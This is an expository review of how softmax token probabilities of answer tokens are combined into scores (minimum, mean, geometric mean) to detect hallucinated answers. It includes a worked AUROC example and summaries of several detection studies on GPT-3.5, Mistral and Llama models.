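# Softmax probabilities of answer tokens as hallucination signals in factual question answering

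## From token probabilities to a score for an answer

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token it writes, it computes a probability between 0 and 1, which measures the weight it gave that token relative to all the others available at that point. When the text answers a factual question, a few of those tokens state the answer. Researchers reduce the probabilities of these tokens to a single score and treat a low score as a sign of a wrong answer, which the field calls a "hallucination".

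The main advantage of using token probabilities to detect wrong answers is that the model already computes them when it writes an answer, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Other methods need a database to check against, a dozen fresh answers to the same question, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. The main doubt is whether the probabilities also track which answers are true, since they describe how likely each token is to come next in a text. Experimental results differ between models, sets of questions, and ways of reducing several probabilities to one. Most of the experiments use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from what it stored in training, without consulting a document.

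### From logits to token probabilities

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new unit. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of "abcababc". Merging "ab" into "d" gives "dcddc", and merging "dc" into "e" gives "ede", which reduces eight symbols to three. On English text, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The most common words become single tokens, while rarer words, including many proper names, remain split into several. This is awkward because factual questions tend to ask for proper names.

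The model then reads the question, together with whatever it has already written, and produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. This raw number is the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities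 of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between the logits. The softmax therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which scores built on raw logits keep.

Users can also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits and raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86, while a temperature of 2 halves the gaps and lowers it to about 0.50. (Krishnamurthy prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from the formula.) A temperature of 1 gives the distribution the model learned in training. Token probabilities are comparable only if they are computed at the same temperature.

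The model then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The *token probability* is the softmax probability of the chosen token. Some papers use a slightly different quantity. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses the largest probability in the vocabulary at each position, regardless of which token the model chose. The two quantities are equal under greedy decoding but can differ under sampling.

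Because the computation restarts after every token, each probability is conditional on everything before it. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

The formula conditions each token's probability on the preceding text, even when that text is false. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of South Carolina and has just written "Charl". The token "eston" will get a probability close to 1 because hardly anything else can follow. The answer is still wrong, since the capital is Columbia, and any uncertainty would have appeared one token earlier, in the probability of "Charl".

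The way models are trained gives some reason to expect a link between these probabilities and the truth. At each position in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Where the training text repeats a fact many times, the model minimizes its penalty by putting nearly all the probability on that fact. Where the text has little information, spreading the probability over several candidates gives a lower average penalty than strongly favoring one. A model that has stored nothing about the mayor of some small town should therefore give a low probability to whatever name it writes. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in base models, which are trained only to predict text. When the text mentions a person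 or thing that such a model has not stored, the model's probability spreads over competing candidates. However, a model can also learn to give a high probability to a falsehood that the training text repeats often, and this reasoning does not cover models that were later trained for some other goal.

Anyone with a model's weights can read every logit, but users of commercial models depend on what the vendor returns. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position. These are enough for the scores described below, which need only the probability of each token the model wrote. A log-probability $l$ corresponds to a probability of $e^l$, so $-0.105$ corresponds to about 0.90.

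### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" in many senses. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 distinct frameworks for hallucination, then adopt a very broad definition that covers any error a model makes, including biased guesses and failures of common sense. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, limit the term to output that looks plausible but is factually incorrect. The difference hardly matters in experiments on factual questions, where a grader compares the model's answer with a known correct answer and counts a mismatch as a hallucination.

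This definition helps because it doesn't mention probability. Krishnamurthy instead says a model hallucinates when it produces a false claim "despite being assigned high probability by the model". Under that definition, a low-probability error would not be a hallucination, so a detector that looks for low probabilities would fail by definition.

A refusal such as "I don't know" is neither right nor wrong, and both Orgad and colleagues and Luo and colleagues remove refusals before they measure anything. Their results therefore show how well a score separates right from wrong among the answers a model does give.

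Grading also adds noise. Orgad and colleagues mostly count an answer as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. Huang and colleagues search the answer for any of a list of accepted names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Both rules are quick, but they sometimes mark a correct answer wrong because it has an unexpected form. Orgad and colleagues found enough such cases in one of their ten datasets that they used a language model to grade it instead. If a detector gives a high score to a correct answer that was marked wrong, this counts as a detector error, so part of any detector's apparent error comes from grading.

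### The tokens that carry the answer

Models rarely reply with just a name. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to name the capital of South Carolina and begins, "It is **Columbia**, a hub for government, culture, and education". The full sentence has 23 words, only one of which answers the question. Orgad and colleagues use the term *exact answer tokens* for the tokens whose modification would change whether the answer is correct. Replacing "Columbia" with "Charleston" makes the answer wrong, while replacing "hub" with "centre" doesn't affect its correctness. In practice, a second language model usually identifies these tokens.

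The test ignores whatever comes after the answer. If the sentence about Columbia then placed the university in the wrong city, the answer would still count as correct, since the question concerned only the capital. Likewise, a low probability on "hub" has no bearing on whether Columbia is the capital. It shows that the model could easily have made some other harmless remark about the city. Phrasing affects even the probability of "Columbia" to some degree, because after "It is" the model might have written "located" or "the city of" before giving the same name.

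Which tokens to score and how to combine their probabilities are therefore separate choices. The formulas below work on any set of tokens, including the whole response, but the reasons for preferring one formula over another are easiest to see on the exact answer tokens alone.

### Five ways to combine the probabilities

Let the chosen tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. The three scores that experiments compare most often are

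$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j p_j, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_j p_j$$

Luo and colleagues write them as Scores-mean, Scores-max and Scores-min, and Orgad and colleagues as Probas-mean, -max and -min. In *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) the minimum over a response goes by the name Min-P. Two further scores come from the product rule for a whole text:

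$$\text{product} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j, \qquad \text{length-normalised probability} = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j\Big)^{1/m} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p_j\Big)$$

Huang and colleagues score answers by length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Its inverse is perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, so flagging answers with high perplexity is equivalent to flagging those with low length-normalised probability.

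For any one answer these scores always fall in the same order:

$$\text{product} \le \text{minimum} \le \text{geometric mean} \le \text{arithmetic mean} \le \text{maximum}$$

The proof is short. The product starts from the smallest probability and multiplies it by numbers no larger than 1, so it cannot exceed the minimum. If every $p_j$ is at least as large as the minimum $a$, then their product is at least $a^m$ and its $m$-th root at least $a$. At the other end, an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. That leaves the two means. Write $A$ for the arithmetic mean and use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$. Putting $x = p_j / A$ and adding over all tokens gives

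$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln\frac{p_j}{A} \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{p_j}{A} - m \;=\; m - m \;=\; 0$$

so the average of $\ln p_j$ is at most $\ln A$, and taking exponentials shows that the geometric mean is at most $A$. The minimum, the two means and the maximum are equal only when all the probabilities are.

This ordering compares the sizes of the scores for a single answer. It doesn't determine which score better separates right answers from wrong ones, because that depends on how each score varies across answers. Choosing a score therefore involves a guess about where in an answer an error will show up.

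The minimum token probability is the right score if an error shows at a single token, wherever that token is in the answer. CVS Health's *Minimum Token Probability*, a documentation page for a software library that scores model output, describes the minimum as the "weakest link" of a response. However, a correct answer can get a low score because of one low-probability token that doesn't affect its correctness, such as a variant spelling or a middle initial. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since adding a token can lower the minimum but never raise it.

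An average suits errors that affect the probabilities of many tokens, where no single one is a reliable signal. It dilutes a signal confined to one token, and more so as the number of high-probability tokens grows. The geometric mean reacts more sharply to one very low value than the arithmetic mean does, because the logarithm of a number near 0 is a large negative number. If an answer has five tokens, four with probability 1 and one with probability 0.2, the minimum is 0.20, the geometric mean 0.72, the arithmetic mean 0.84 and the maximum 1. If the answer has twenty tokens and still only one at 0.2, the geometric mean rises to 0.92 and the arithmetic mean to 0.96, while the minimum stays at 0.20.

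The product of the token probabilities keeps the full effect of each low probability, but it shrinks as the answer gets longer, even when every token is likely. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60. The product makes sense when answers have similar lengths, or when longer answers are more likely to be wrong. The maximum is low only if every token in the answer has a low probability, so it would be useful if errors lowered even the highest token probability.

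### One token, or several

When an answer has only one token ($m = 1$), all five formulas return $p_1$. Results from Orgad and colleagues fit this well. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model has to label by sentiment, the answer is a short fixed label. For Mistral-7B, the mean, minimum and maximum over the exact answer tokens all reached the same detection score, 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Over the whole response, which included other tokens, they scored 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively.

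When a name is split into several tokens, the first often determines the rest, so the later tokens tend to have higher probabilities. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured this effect in the reasoning that five models wrote on competition mathematics and science questions. They found about 137 million occurrences of words split into two tokens and averaged the logarithm of the top probability at each position. The average was $-0.22$ at the first token and $-0.02$ at the second, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.98. For words split into three tokens, the figures were about 0.77, 0.96 and 0.99. They suggest that the first token helps to select the word and the later ones complete its spelling. The data covered words of every kind in long chains of reasoning, not names in answers to trivia questions, but the proposed cause applies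 to names at least as strongly.

This makes the maximum token probability a poor score. When a later token of a name follows almost automatically from the earlier ones, the maximum is close to 1, both for a wrong answer such as "Charleston" and for a correct one. The small differences that remain between right and wrong answers depend mostly on spelling.

Unsupported text shows a similar pattern. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used a corpus of responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which annotators had marked the unsupported stretches. They tested how well simple scores, such as perplexity and the spread of the distribution, separate marked tokens from unmarked ones. In all four models, the detection score was close to 0.8 for the first token of a marked stretch but barely above 0.5 for later tokens. This is what one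 would expect if a model commits itself at one token and then merely continues. However, the result for the first token varied a great deal within single responses. The setting also differs from closed-book answering because the models had a document to work from, and the marked stretches were typically six or eight tokens long, longer than most names.

An answer's first token does not always distinguish it from other answers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) notes that many university names start with "University", including 29 of the 69 in its list of universities that people attended. In its list of people's mothers, 61% of the distinct names share their first token with at least one other name. A model can assign "University" a probability near 1 but assign a low probability to the later token that identifies which university it is. The minimum token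 probability still reflects this uncertainty because it is the lowest value at any position. The maximum is again near 1, this time because of the opening token.

### Measuring a score: five invented answers

To compare the scores, researchers need a measure of how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard choice is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler meaning. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. With $S^+$ for the score of the correct answer and $S^-$ for that of the wrong one,

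$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Some papers multiply AUROC by 100, so 0.85 appears as 85.

The table below has five answers to five different questions. All the token probabilities in it are invented.

| Answer | Truth | Token probabilities | Minimum | Geometric mean | Mean | Maximum |
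|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.62, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| C | correct | 0.45, 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| E | correct | 0.97, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| B | wrong | 0.21, 0.94, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| D | wrong | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Three correct answers and two wrong ones make six correct-wrong pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score, and ½ if the scores are tied.

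| Pair (correct, wrong) | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, B | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| E, D | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| AUROC (total ÷ 6) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The minimum and the mean rank only one pair differently, B and C. Answer B has one very low-probability token followed by three high-probability ones, which raise its mean above that of C, a correct answer with only two tokens, but don't affect its minimum. The maximum does worse than guessing because four of the five answers tie at 0.99 and the only one below that, C, is correct. Answer D is wrong, but the model gave all its tokens high probability, so every score ranks it above A and C, except that the maximum ties it with A.

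The other two scores differ only in how they treat length. The product is 0.41 for C and 0.19 for B, so it ranks that pair correctly and reaches an AUROC of 0.67. The geometric mean takes a square root for C and a fourth root for B, which reverses their order, and its AUROC is 0.50.

In this example, the order of minimum, mean and maximum depends on the numbers chosen. If we replace C with a correct answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.20, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the minimum puts it just below B and drops to 0.50. The mean puts it just above B and rises to 0.67, and the maximum ties on every pair and reaches 0.50. Only data can show which of these patterns real answers resemble.

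AUROC also depends on which answers are paired. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with ten answers to each of two questions. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and all ten score 1; on the hard question, one is correct and all ten score 0. Across all twenty answers, AUROC is 0.9, but within either question it is 0.5 because all ten answers have the same score. Experiments on factual questions usually take one answer per question and pool them, as in the table above. A high AUROC there means that the score separates the questions a model gets right from the ones it gets wrong, but not necessarily that it could pick the best of several answers to the same question.

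AUROC also does not provide a cut-off. Using the minimum token probability in practice requires choosing a value below which an answer counts as suspect. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.5 flags B, which is wrong, and C, which is correct, but misses D, which is also wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would flag D, but also every correct answer except E.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score in the table would not change the results. Calibration requires the scores to match how often answers are right, so that answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Researchers measure it separately, often as expected calibration error. A score can rank answers well even if it is far too high throughout, and a score that gave every answer the model's overall accuracy would be calibrated but could not rank them.

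## The 2023 experiments that tied low probability to false statements

In 2023 two research groups tested whether false statements in a model's writing tend to have low token probabilities. Both used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model that returned its token probabilities, and both had it write short encyclopedia-style articles rather than answer questions. The argument for expecting such a link is based on how models are trained, and it depends on two premises that don't always hold.

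### Why a missing fact should lower the probability

Suppose a passage occurs 100 times in the training data, followed by "Paris" 90 times and "Lyon" 10 times. The model gets the same input each time, so it gives the same probabilities each time. Its average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.33, when those probabilities match the frequencies, with 0.9 for "Paris" and 0.1 for "Lyon". Raising "Paris" to 0.99 increases the average to 0.47 because the loss on the ten occurrences of "Lyon" becomes much larger. An even split gives an average of 0.69.

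The same holds for any number of continuations. Let $q_i$ be the share of cases in which token $i$ came next, and $p_i$ the probability the model gives it. The inequality $\ln x \le x - 1$, which earlier put the geometric mean below the arithmetic mean, now gives

$$\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\Big) \;=\; \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i \;\le\; 0$$

where the sums run over the tokens that did come next at least once. The average penalty $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$ is therefore never smaller than $-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$, which is the penalty when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws the conclusion that such training promotes calibration, provided the training data resemble the task the model later faces.

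Real models only partly reach this optimum. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the Pythia models' next-token probabilities with the frequencies in their public training text. For a fifth of the sampled contexts, the two distributions were almost identical, and shifting at most 0.56% of the probability would make them match. They differed widely in a long tail of contexts, and the models did particularly poorly on common contexts with many different continuations.

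All of Izzo's contexts occurred in the training text. A question about a person usually doesn't occur there word for word, so the model has to draw on what it stored from related text. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates what should happen with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on many texts about Messi should give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the distribution over professions is flat, so whichever word the model writes has a low probability and is likely to be false.

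In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. A model that has learned only that birthdays fall fairly evenly over the year would give each date a probability of about 1/365. If it writes the day first, any particular day gets about 0.03 and the month about 0.08, so the minimum, mean and maximum token probabilities are all low. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model must make such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

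Experiments with small models support the idea that probability spreads over plausible answers when a model hasn't learned the specific fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. Early in training, the models performed like an ideal predictor that has only the overall frequency of each birthplace or employer. They stayed at that level for a while before they began to learn which value belonged to which person.

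*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found a similar drift in models that had to answer with one of four letters. As the questions became less familiar, one model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters, while another's approached half B and half C. The two models differed only in the mix of answers attached to the unfamiliar examples in their training. A model's predictions on unfamiliar questions therefore depend on its training examples and aren't always evenly spread.

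### Two premises that can fail

A correct answer can get a low probability because the model divides probability among several correct wordings. Treating low probability as a sign of a wrong answer assumes instead that the distribution is spread out because the model lacks the fact.

Catching all the wrong answers also requires assuming that a model spreads its probability across several answers when it lacks the fact. But in their own experiment, Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as their models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. The models were less confident overall about these people than about those they had been trained on, so a score could still partly separate the two groups, but less cleanly than the argument predicts.

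Later training with other goals can also make the probabilities differ from the frequencies. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) attributes the success of token probabilities on factual questions to the same difference between facts a model has stored and facts it lacks, but finds that the strength of the signal varied across three model families.

### Earlier work on classifiers and translation

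Researchers used softmax probabilities to spot errors well before they had large language models to test. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) studied classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, and scored each decision by the probability of the chosen label. The AUROC was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.87 for photographs sorted into 100 classes, and 0.82 for the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. The film review result is close to what Orgad and colleagues later measured with Mistral-7B.

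Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading the probability as the chance that a decision is correct. The digit classifier's wrong decisions had an average probability of 0.86, and it assigned random noise a probability of 0.91. The probability helped separate correct decisions from errors only because correct decisions had even higher values.

The method came closer to its present form in machine translation, where the probabilities of many tokens have to be combined into one score. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a German-English translation model and had professional translators label 3,415 of its outputs. They scored each output by the average log-probability of its tokens, which is the logarithm of the length-normalised probability. This score detected hallucinations better than any other method that works without a reference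 translation, including several designed for the purpose.

However, Guerreiro and colleagues used "hallucination" to mean translations detached from the source, such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for a German sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows. They did not count wrong names or dates, so their result provides little evidence about fluent sentences with one false detail.

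### Key concepts in GPT-3.5 articles

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied false details in articles written by text-davinci-003. They asked the model to write about 150 topics from sport, music, politics and other fields, then checked the first five sentences of each article by searching the web. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or, in a few cases, if they found no evidence either way. By this standard, 47.5% of the sentences were hallucinated.

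To decide which tokens to score, Varshney and colleagues gave each sentence back to the model that wrote it and told it to list the important key phrases. For a sentence about a physician born in London in 1820 who "studied medicine at the University of London", the model listed "London", "1820", "medicine" and "University of London". A standard tool for finding names and dates missed "medicine", while a keyword extractor added "born". The model's lists contained 3.3 concepts per sentence on average, with about 1.8 words each. These concepts serve much the same purpose as the exact answer tokens in a reply to a question, except that one sentence can make several claims. The researchers judged each concept true or false separately.

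They then scored each concept in three ways, using the mean of its token probabilities, the minimum, and the length-normalised probability (their "normalized product"). They expected the minimum to work best, because uncertainty about a name like "Joe Biden" lowers the probability of "Joe" but barely affects that of "Biden".

As expected, the share of false concepts fell as the minimum rose, and the probabilities of true concepts were about 0.15 higher on average than those of false ones. But Varshney and colleagues plotted the share of false concepts on a scale from 30% to 70%, so even concepts with a minimum near 1 were often false. About a third of all concepts were false, judging by the error rates they report for their web check.

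They compared the three aggregates by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, and recall is the share of false items that the detector flags. Flagging more items raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off. A perfect detector has an area of 1, while a random one has an area of about the share of false items in the data, so the score for guessing depends on the dataset, unlike with AUROC.

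The minimum had the largest area of the three, but Varshney and colleagues drew the curves without printing the areas, so it is hard to tell how much the choice mattered. In a separate comparison, on detecting false sentences, they report an area of 0.568 for the minimum over all the tokens of a sentence and 0.623 for the minimum over the concept tokens alone. Guessing would give about 0.475, because 47.5% of the sentences were false, so both scores were useful but weak.

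The paper's best-known figure, a recall of 87.7% on false concepts, measures a separate check rather than the token probabilities. In this check, the model wrote a yes/no question about each concept ("Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?"), ran a web search and answered the question from the results. For this measurement, Varshney and colleagues checked every concept, whatever its score, and 58% of the concepts flagged were false. When the model answered the same questions from memory, recall fell to 46%.

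The complete system used the scores to pick low-probability concepts to check by search. It repaired each faulty sentence before the model wrote the next one, and the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. That drop reflects the search and the repair as well as the scores.

### Sentence scores in SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues proposed a different detector, which compares several texts on the same subject, and tested token probabilities as a rival to it. They drew 238 subjects, mostly people, from among the longest articles in WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, so as to avoid very obscure ones. Text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3, wrote a passage about each. This produced 1,908 sentences, which annotators sorted into three groups:

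- 761 (39.9%) had a "major inaccuracy", meaning that the whole sentence was made up;
- 631 (33.1%) had a "minor inaccuracy", meaning that some of the information was false;
- 516 (27.0%) were accurate.

Two annotators labeled 201 of the sentences and agreed substantially on whether each was accurate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

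In SelfCheckGPT, 73% of the model's sentences were at least partly false, a much higher share than in the articles of Varshney and colleagues. One likely reason is length. The SelfCheckGPT passages averaged eight sentences, while Varshney and colleagues looked only at the first five, and they found that a sentence was more often false when an earlier one was. The mix of topics also differed.

Manakul and colleagues gave each sentence two scores, both built from negative log-probabilities, so that a high score is the warning sign:

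$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (-\ln p_j), \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j\,(-\ln p_j)$$

Because $-\ln p$ grows as $p$ shrinks, its maximum over a sentence's tokens is the negative logarithm of the minimum token probability, $\max_j(-\ln p_j) = -\ln(\min_j p_j)$. A sentence whose least likely token has probability 0.21 gets a score of 1.56. Similarly, the average of $-\ln p$ is the negative logarithm of the length-normalised probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Taking logarithms does not change how either score ranks the sentences, so comparing the maximum with the average is equivalent to comparing the minimum probability with the geometric mean.

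The table gives the areas under the precision-recall curves for three tasks. The middle row shows how well the scores identify wholly false sentences when the 32 entirely made-up passages are excluded.

| Sentences to find | Guessing | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly or partly false | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.875 |
| Wholly false, in passages not entirely made up | 0.297 | 0.389 | 0.359 |
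| Accurate | 0.270 | 0.540 | 0.505 |

Both scores beat guessing on every task. The minimum was better on the first task and the geometric mean on the other two. The first and last rows may differ because a single very unlikely token is good evidence of an error, while its absence is weaker evidence that the sentence is true. The scores also covered every token of the sentence, around 23 on average, so the lowest probability could belong to a harmless choice of word. Varshney and colleagues had reduced that problem by scoring only the concepts.

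The minimum probability closes 54% of the gap between guessing and a perfect detector on the first task, but only 9% on the task in the middle row. Part of its success on the first task may therefore come from separating passages about subjects the model knew little about from passages about subjects it knew better, which is easier than finding the false sentence in a mostly accurate passage. The comparison is inconclusive because the middle task also moved partly false sentences from the group to be flagged to the group to be left alone.

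Manakul and colleagues also ranked whole passages by how false they were. The geometric mean and the minimum correlated almost equally well with the annotators' ratings, at 0.57 and 0.58.

The probabilities had to come from the model that wrote the text. When Manakul and colleagues took them from LLaMA-30B instead, the area for false sentences dropped to 0.754 for the geometric mean and 0.740 for the minimum, barely above the 0.730 expected from guessing. Across passages, the minimum even correlated negatively with the annotators' ratings. The researchers suggest that models phrase things differently, so a common word can be improbable under a model with a different style. A user who can't get the original model's probabilities therefore can't simply substitute another model's.

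Their own detector, SelfCheckGPT, doesn't use token probabilities. It has the model write 20 more passages on the same subject, then prompts a language model to judge whether each one supports the sentence in question. It scored 0.934 on false sentences and 0.671 on accurate ones, well above either token score, but it requires the 20 extra passages and a further model call for each sentence-passage pair.

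## Scoring only the words that carry the answer

Varshney and colleagues detected false sentences more reliably when they scored only the key concepts in each sentence. Orgad and colleagues tested the same idea on answers to questions. They computed each score over the whole response and over the exact answer tokens alone, for four models and ten datasets.

### Four models, ten datasets

Two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, are base models, and the other two are their instruction-tuned versions. All four are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The datasets cover five kinds of task:

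- closed-book factual questions: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Movies (who played a given character in a given film);
- questions with a supporting text: HotpotQA again, now with Wikipedia documents, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with the relevant Wikipedia page;
- common-sense reasoning: Winobias and Winogrande, which ask which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, and NLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither;
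- arithmetic word problems (Math);
- the IMDB film reviews.

Most test sets had 10,000 questions, but Winobias had about 1,500 and Math about 650. The models answered in free text, with greedy decoding and little or no instruction about format, because Orgad and colleagues wanted responses like those ordinary users get. They added a worked example only for IMDB, where they otherwise couldn't tell whether a response was correct, even by reading it.

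TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each reference answer for grading by string search. Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals and responses from which they couldn't extract an answer.

The main text of the paper reports scores built on logits. Only the appendix rows labeled "Probas" apply the softmax, so those are the rows that measure token probabilities. The paper is not entirely clear about what the "Logits" rows contain, since it mentions log-probabilities and prints a formula that averages probabilities. The "Logits" values can't be log-probabilities, because taking logarithms preserves order, so the minimum would have the same AUROC in both sets of rows. But for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the whole-response minimum reaches 0.75 in the "Logits" row and 0.79 in the "Probas" row.

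### Finding the answer inside a response

Orgad and colleagues use their definition of exact answer tokens only to check the extraction by hand. When a task has a fixed set of possible answers, they use simple rules to find the label in the response. For open-ended questions, they first search the response for the reference answer and, if it is there, take its tokens as the exact answer tokens.

A wrong answer usually has no such match. In that case, they give Mistral-7B-Instruct the question, the response and a few worked examples, and tell it to copy the short answer or write "NO ANSWER". If the text it returns does not appear word for word in the response, they try again, for up to five attempts in total.

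The reported extraction success rates of 0.95 to 0.99 come from a separate trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, in which each model extracted answers from its own output. The two base models reached 0.99, and the two instruction-tuned models reached 0.95 and 0.96. The trial shows that models can do this themselves, but it does not measure how often the procedure in the main experiments picked the right words.

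Some detectors work without extracting the answer. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes one that gives every token a hallucination score and trains on the highest-scoring tokens in each response. This training requires only a right-or-wrong label for each response, but taking the minimum or mean token probability requires no training.

### Could unequal extraction bias the scores?

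For efficiency, Orgad and colleagues use string matching to locate correct answers in responses to open-ended questions, and a language model to locate wrong ones. But the two methods may select different amounts of text.

One TriviaQA question asks which French Canadian became prime minister of Canada in 1968. Suppose a response says "Pierre Trudeau" and the search matches only the accepted form "Trudeau". After "Pierre", that surname has a probability close to 1. For a wrong response, the extractor might copy "Jean Chrétien" in full, including "Jean", the token that determined which name followed. The minimum token probability would then be lower for the wrong answer even if the model had been equally uncertain about both names.

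Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about grading in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If grading errors are independent of a score, they add noise and at worst pull its AUROC toward 0.5, but if they correlate with the score, they push the AUROC systematically up or down. In their experiments, response length was a competitive detector when they graded answers by word overlap, but ranked last when a language model graded them. Their theorem concerns faulty labels, but unequal extraction can skew the AUROC in much the same way even when the labels are right, because it makes the score depend on the labels.

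Discarding responses without an extractable answer can also affect the results. The search marks a response as correct only if it contains a match, so nearly all the discarded responses to open-ended questions are wrong. Orgad and colleagues discard them so that failed extraction doesn't itself become a sign of a wrong answer, but this also removes the vaguest wrong responses from the test.

Their IMDB results suggest that exact tokens help even without any such bias. As with Mistral-7B, the label is a single token whether it is right or wrong, so length can't affect the result and all three exact-token scores are the same. They are 0.84 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 0.88 for Llama-3-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The whole-response scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct were close to chance, at 0.54, 0.51 and 0.48.

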